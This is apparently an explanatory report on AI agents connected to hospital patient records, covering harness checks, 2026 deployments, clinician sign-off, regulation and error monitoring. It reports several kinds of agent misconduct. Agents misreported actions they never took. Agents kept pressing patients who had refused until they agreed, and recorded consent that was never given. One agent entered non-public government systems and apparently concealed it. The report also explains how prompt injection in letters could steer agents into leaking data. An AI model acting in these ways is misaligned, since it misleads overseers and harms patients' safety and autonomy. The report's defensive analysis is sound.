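The harness can insert these values into a fixed sentence: "Your appointment is on Friday, July 3, at 9:30 a.m." The model writes the rest of the reply, and the harness rejects that text if it gives a different date for the appointment. If the patient asked for July 2, the harness should show both dates and ask whether the new one is acceptable.

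A summary of a longer run needs more structure. The agent can submit a list of actions, each marked as done, proposed or conditional, and every action marked as done must include the identifier that the server returned. The harness compares the list with the log of executed calls and then with the record itself, because a tool's success message isn't proof, as MedAgentBench's original harness showed. For the adrenal patient and a few invented variations, the comparison might work like this:

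| Agent's report | Log and record | Response of the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology referral: done | No referral | Hold the report and return the mismatch to the agent |
| Cardiology referral if blood pressure is still high in six weeks: conditional | No referral | Create a dated reminder for the clinic |
| Hydrocortisone raised to 20 mg a day: done | Order for 15 mg a day | Hold the report and show both doses |
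| No mention of a blood test | Order for a blood test | Add the order to the report |
| One potassium order: done | Two potassium orders | Alert a pharmacist |

The harness should generate the readable summary from the checked list. If the agent writes the summary separately, another model has to extract the claims from its prose, and that model may miss some.

This comparison catches actions that the agent reported but didn't take, but not necessary orders that are missing from both the report and the record, as may have happened in some of the repeated runs with Llama. *PhysicianBench*'s grading software can detect such omissions only because physicians decided in advance which orders each case needs.

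Where a workflow has a defined end, the harness can also check whether the case has reached it. It could keep the shoulder surgery request open until the agent submits it or records a reason for stopping. That rule would have caught the cataract case too, because the insurer's system contained no decision. But the harness must also accept a patient's refusal as an end. In 337 of the failed care management runs, the agent kept rephrasing the offer until a patient who had refused said yes, and a harness that accepted only enrolment would encourage this.

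In a few other runs, the agent recorded consent although the patient had never agreed. The report and the record match, but both are wrong. The harness could require the agent to attach the patient's exact words to the consent field, and could then check that those words appear in the transcript. A person would still have to decide whether they amount to consent.

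## Hospitals connecting agents to patient records in 2026

Experimental agents could prescribe freely because no patient would receive the drugs. The agents that hospitals connected to live patient records in 2026 mostly read and summarise those records. A few handle parts of scheduling or draft orders, and a clinician usually has to approve any change to a patient's treatment.

### ChatGPT can read the record but not change it

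In September 2026, OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare, its chatbot for hospitals, to Epic's patient-record system. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) puts Epic's share of the acute-care records market at 43.7%, so the connection could reach many hospitals. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) names seven launch partners, including HCA Healthcare, Boston Children's Hospital and UCSF, where the 2013 antibiotic overdose happened. UCSF is also a pilot site.

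OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains the setup. An administrator enters the address of the hospital's FHIR server and chooses which staff may use the plugin. Each staff member signs in with their own Epic account, so the plugin can open only the charts that person is already allowed to open. A clinician can then ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT answers from the notes, medications, diagnoses, visits and laboratory results.

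The plugin can't update records, place orders or message patients. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* also reports, citing the company, that the plugin writes nothing back. So there are no actions to approve, and a clinician who wants to act on an answer has to place the order in Epic as usual.

This prevents the agent from placing a wrong or duplicate order itself, but it can still retrieve the wrong data. If a search returns an old potassium result, the summary will contain the old number, and the clinician may base a dose on it. The agent could also retrieve the wrong patient's record. In OpenAI's sample prompts, the clinician identifies the patient by record number or full name, and two patients can share a name. The guide gives no rule for handling shared names.

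OpenAI also describes a version that runs inside Epic's screens. The clinician already has a chart open there, so software could take the patient's identifier from it.

To test the connection, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers in 27 kinds of clinical work, such as medication reviews and handoff summaries. Of the 4,363 ratings, 99.1% were safe and about 40 were not. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and a safe answer can still be incomplete. The result also doesn't show how many look-ups failed or returned only part of the data. ChatGPT links its statements to the chart, which helps clinicians check them, but the links don't help them find information missing from a summary.

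OpenAI tells hospitals to try the plugin on synthetic records before connecting it to real ones. This test should reveal a wrong address or a missing permission, but it is less likely to reveal problems like the one with Chen's agent, which missed a drug because the entry had no code. The guide also doesn't ask hospitals to repeat the test when the model changes.

One piece of the guide's advice would also suit an agent. An administrator who gets an error while creating the plugin should check whether it is already in the list before trying again, because a second attempt could create a duplicate. The repeated potassium order is the same problem, but with more serious potential consequences.

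### Agents that schedule and draft orders

In February 2026, Epic released its own tool, AI Charting, which listens to a visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues up orders based on the conversation. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* reported that seven organisations were using it at release. By August, the charting tool was live in more than 70 specialties, according to Fierce Healthcare.

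A queued order is a complete set of parameters awaiting a signature. The model has already chosen the drug and perhaps the dose, so the draft can contain any error described so far except a duplicate caused by a lost reply.

Epic also sells Agent Factory, which lets hospital staff build agents without writing code. Early adopters, including Advocate Health, are using it now, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) reports that Advocate's pharmacy agent summarises the patient's history and a pharmacist verifies the order. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) describes Advocate's agents as autonomous and "handling inpatient pharmacy", which makes their role sound larger, as if they dispense drugs.

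Advocate's other agents take actions, automating parts of scheduling for infusions, which are drugs given slowly into a vein, and parts of the messages that prepare patients for treatment. The messages go through MyChart, Epic's app for patients. HLTH gives no error rates for these agents and doesn't specify whether a nurse approves each message. The risk is similar to that in *PatientAgentBench*, where agents told patients July 2 when the tool had returned July 3. A wrong date could cause a patient to miss an infusion, which may delay treatment as well as waste their time.

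Hospitals also use agents for patient outreach. Lubell's *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails* lists outreach among the kinds of work that AI is already changing in health systems. Hospitals have good reason to start with tasks like these, because a scheduling agent has a narrow job and a patient who gets a strange message can phone the clinic.

Hospitals are much more reluctant to let an agent treat patients unsupervised. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (2025) describes a survey in which health system leaders considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes care because they doubted its data accuracy and patient safety. A vendor released the survey, but hospitals' own policies show similar caution. At BJC and Washington University in St. Louis, Epic's software drafts replies to patients' messages. WashU IT stresses that the software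 never sends the replies itself, and a member of the care team always reviews them first. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital group in Houston, has a similar arrangement for notes that explain test results.

The number of hospitals running agents is uncertain. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security and AI officials in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were testing them. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, a digital security company that benefits if hospitals worry about agents.

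In the same survey, 72% of leaders said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval. That figure is a share of leaders, not of agents, and "AI tools" may include ordinary chatbots. It still suggests that a hospital's official list of agents is incomplete, and a hospital can't set limits on tool calls from an agent it doesn't know about.

### What a clinician can check before signing

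Clinician sign-off has several advantages. The clinician may know things that the record doesn't contain, such as that the patient vomited the last potassium tablet. The draft hasn't entered the chart yet, so a wrong one wastes only the time it takes to delete it. Sign-off also keeps a person responsible for the order. Dinc and Ardic argue for explicit human approval of every high-impact action for much the same reasons.

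But a reviewer can catch only errors that the screen makes visible. Suppose an agent drafts the potassium order, and the screen shows the patient's name, the drug's label and the dose:

| What went wrong | What the clinician sees | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is ten times too high | Potassium chloride, 300 mEq | The dose itself, if the clinician reads it |
| The agent used last week's potassium level | Potassium chloride, 30 mEq | The result and its date beside the dose |
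| The code belongs to another drug | Potassium chloride, 30 mEq | A label that software looks up from the code |
| The agent never drafted a needed order | Nothing | A list of the orders the case requires |
| The reply is lost and software sends the order twice | One correct order, before the fault occurs | A search of the chart afterwards |

Only the first error is plain on the screen.

The error in the third row depends on a common design. In Bellibatlu's repeated runs, the agents wrote different labels beside the same code, so the labels were the model's own text. If the screen displays that text, a clinician can approve "potassium chloride" while the pharmacy receives the code for something else. The remedy is for the record system to look up the name from the code and ignore the model's label.

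Most of the errors in MIRA's prescriptions were in the structured fields, not the written instructions. A clinician who read only the instructions would have approved nearly all of them. The clinician's screen should therefore show the exact values the software will act on.

Even a good screen helps only if the clinician reads it, and the volume of messages creates a strong temptation to skim. BJC and WashU clinicians receive more than 5 million messages a year, according to WashU IT. If the software drafted a reply to every message and a clinician spent 30 seconds checking each one, the checking would take about 42,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 20 people.

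Studies of older safeguards suggest that clinicians skim warnings. They override dose alerts in large numbers, and asking them to confirm the patient's identity in a pop-up window prevented far fewer errors than making them retype it. Those studies tested warnings about orders that clinicians had placed themselves. Clinicians might check an agent's drafts less carefully, because they have to reconstruct the reasons for an order they didn't write, or more carefully, if they trust software less than they trust themselves.

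Agents that summarise charts save nurses time by reducing how much they read, but this also makes the agents' errors harder to catch. ECU Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, uses agents built on Epic's platform to summarise charts. HLTH reports that one of them saves nurses about 20 hours of chart review a week and, according to ECU, has produced no hallucinations. Nurses would discover a hallucination by reading the chart, so the second claim is hard to assess unless somebody audits a sample of summaries against the full charts. The claim also doesn't cover omissions, which wouldn't count as hallucinations.

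HLTH attributes the time saved to the agent that writes summaries for patient transfers, while Epic attributes it to the one that writes summaries for discharge rounds.

More accurate agents make clinician sign-off less effective but may still make patients safer. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 drafted orders, an agent that gets 1% wrong makes 100 errors. If clinicians are alert and catch 60, the other 40 reach the record. An agent that gets 0.1% wrong makes 10 errors. Its reviewers almost never see a mistake, so they grow careless and catch only 2, and 8 reach the record.

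A hospital that relies on sign-off should know which of these situations it is in. It could show clinicians drafts with deliberate errors in a training system and count how many they catch. Clinicians who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so the result would be an upper limit on the share of errors they catch in routine work.

Clinician sign-off works best on questions that only a person can answer. Software can confirm the patient's number, recalculate the dose and look up the code before the draft appears, leaving the clinician to decide, for example, whether the patient should have potassium at all.

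### What the law requires

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some medical software from the FDA's rules for devices. One exemption covers administrative support, including appointment schedules, so Advocate's scheduling agents probably qualify. Another covers software that gives recommendations to clinicians, if it doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

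An agent that orders potassium without a clinician's sign-off can hardly meet the second condition for exemption, because it leaves no recommendation to review. A company that removed sign-off could therefore turn an exempt product into a regulated device, and would then have to validate the software and assess later changes, such as a new model. The exemption also depends on the clinician being able to see why the agent chose 30 mEq, and a screen that shows only the dose doesn't give the reason.

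The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. It doesn't specifically require logs to include the parameters of each tool call.

The European Union's rules are more explicit. Its Medical Device Regulation usually requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk. High-risk systems must log events automatically and let people oversee them, and the Act mentions the danger that overseers will rely too much on the output. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a routine model update may not count as substantial.

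As passed, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

Neither the American nor the European laws mention tool calls. The AI Act's general rules on accuracy and robustness come closest to requiring parameter validation, but a hospital that wants software to check every dose against the patient's weight should put that in its contract with the vendor.

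### Text from outside the hospital

An agent that reads a patient's chart also reads text from outside the hospital, such as referral letters, patient messages and web pages. This text can contain a sentence that looks like an instruction, and the model receives it in the same stream as the doctor's request. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Bettelheim reports that experts worry an outsider could use it to make a physician's agent look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems.

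Access rights limit the damage an agent can do. OpenAI's plugin has the permissions of the clinician who signs in, so it can't open charts that the clinician isn't allowed to see. But a hospital doctor may be able to open thousands of charts, far more than any one question requires. Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. For the potassium order, that could mean permission to read one patient's laboratory results and place one order within ten minutes. Kelly's company sells products for managing access, but his suggestion is sound.

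Read-only access to the chart isn't enough to protect patient data if the agent has other tools. The same ChatGPT workspace can connect to Slack, Google Drive and Salesforce, according to OpenAI. If one of those connections lets the agent send or save text, a hidden instruction could cause it to move patient data out of the hospital without changing the record. An administrator has to assess the tools together, because each may be harmless alone.

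The origin of each value matters too, even when nobody is attacking. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario, where an Otter transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The addresses were presumably well formed, so a schema would have accepted them, but the agent took them from an old invitation instead of a list of people entitled to the information.

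Software can record where each parameter came from. The patient's identifier should come from the session, the drug from the clinician's request and the potassium level from a laboratory result. If a recipient or a dose came from a letter, the software can block the call.

Blocking every such value would make the agent much less useful, since a discharge letter from another hospital may be the only record of a patient's new dose. In that case, the harness can display the sentence from the letter and have the clinician approve that one value. This uses the clinician's attention better than a general request to approve the order, because the clinician can see exactly what is in doubt.

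An agent can also exceed its authority without any hidden instruction. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia entered non-public parts of a government network and appeared to try to conceal what it had done. A credential that opened only public pages would work whatever the agent tried, while a prompt telling it to stay on those pages would be weak protection.

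### How errors would come to light

In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, extended its reporting network so that healthcare providers can report risks related to AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A shared network is useful because a faulty tool definition may cause one odd order in each of 50 hospitals, and no single hospital would see a pattern.

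An error is reported only if somebody notices it and connects it to an agent. The Ontario breach was easy to notice because 65 people received the email. A wrong dose in an order that a doctor has signed looks like the doctor's mistake. Record systems should therefore mark every order an agent drafts and keep the mark after a clinician signs it.

People may also report less as a tool becomes familiar. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant inside Epic at a European university hospital. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it. After the hospital opened it to everyone, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations over five months, about six times as many per month, but the volume of feedback fell. Yuksel takes this as a sign that routine use reduces voluntary reporting and that hospitals also need automated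 monitoring, though the assistant may have improved or users may have had less to add.

Dinc and Ardic suggest monitoring, among other things, how often clinicians override the agent, unusual patterns of actions, and differences in performance between groups of patients. If the override rate falls from 8% of drafted orders one month to 2% the next, the agent may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped reading the drafts. A pharmacist can find out which by checking a random sample of the orders clinicians left unchanged.

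Monitoring matters most after a change. ECU shortened its discharge summaries soon after launch because users found them too long, and HLTH reports that satisfaction rose substantially. Higher satisfaction is not evidence that the shorter summaries left out the right things. Hospitals could keep a set of old cases with known answers and rerun it after every change to the prompt, the tools or the model. They should compare the parameters of each tool call as well as the final text, since a wrong dose may leave the text unchanged.

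Reports to ECRI can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many tool calls agents make in hospitals or what share of the errors people notice. Reports would still help explain individual cases if they included the tool call, the tool's reply, the model version and a copy of the screen that the clinician approved. Without the original tool call, an investigator can't tell whether the model wrote the wrong dose or the clinician changed a correct one before signing.
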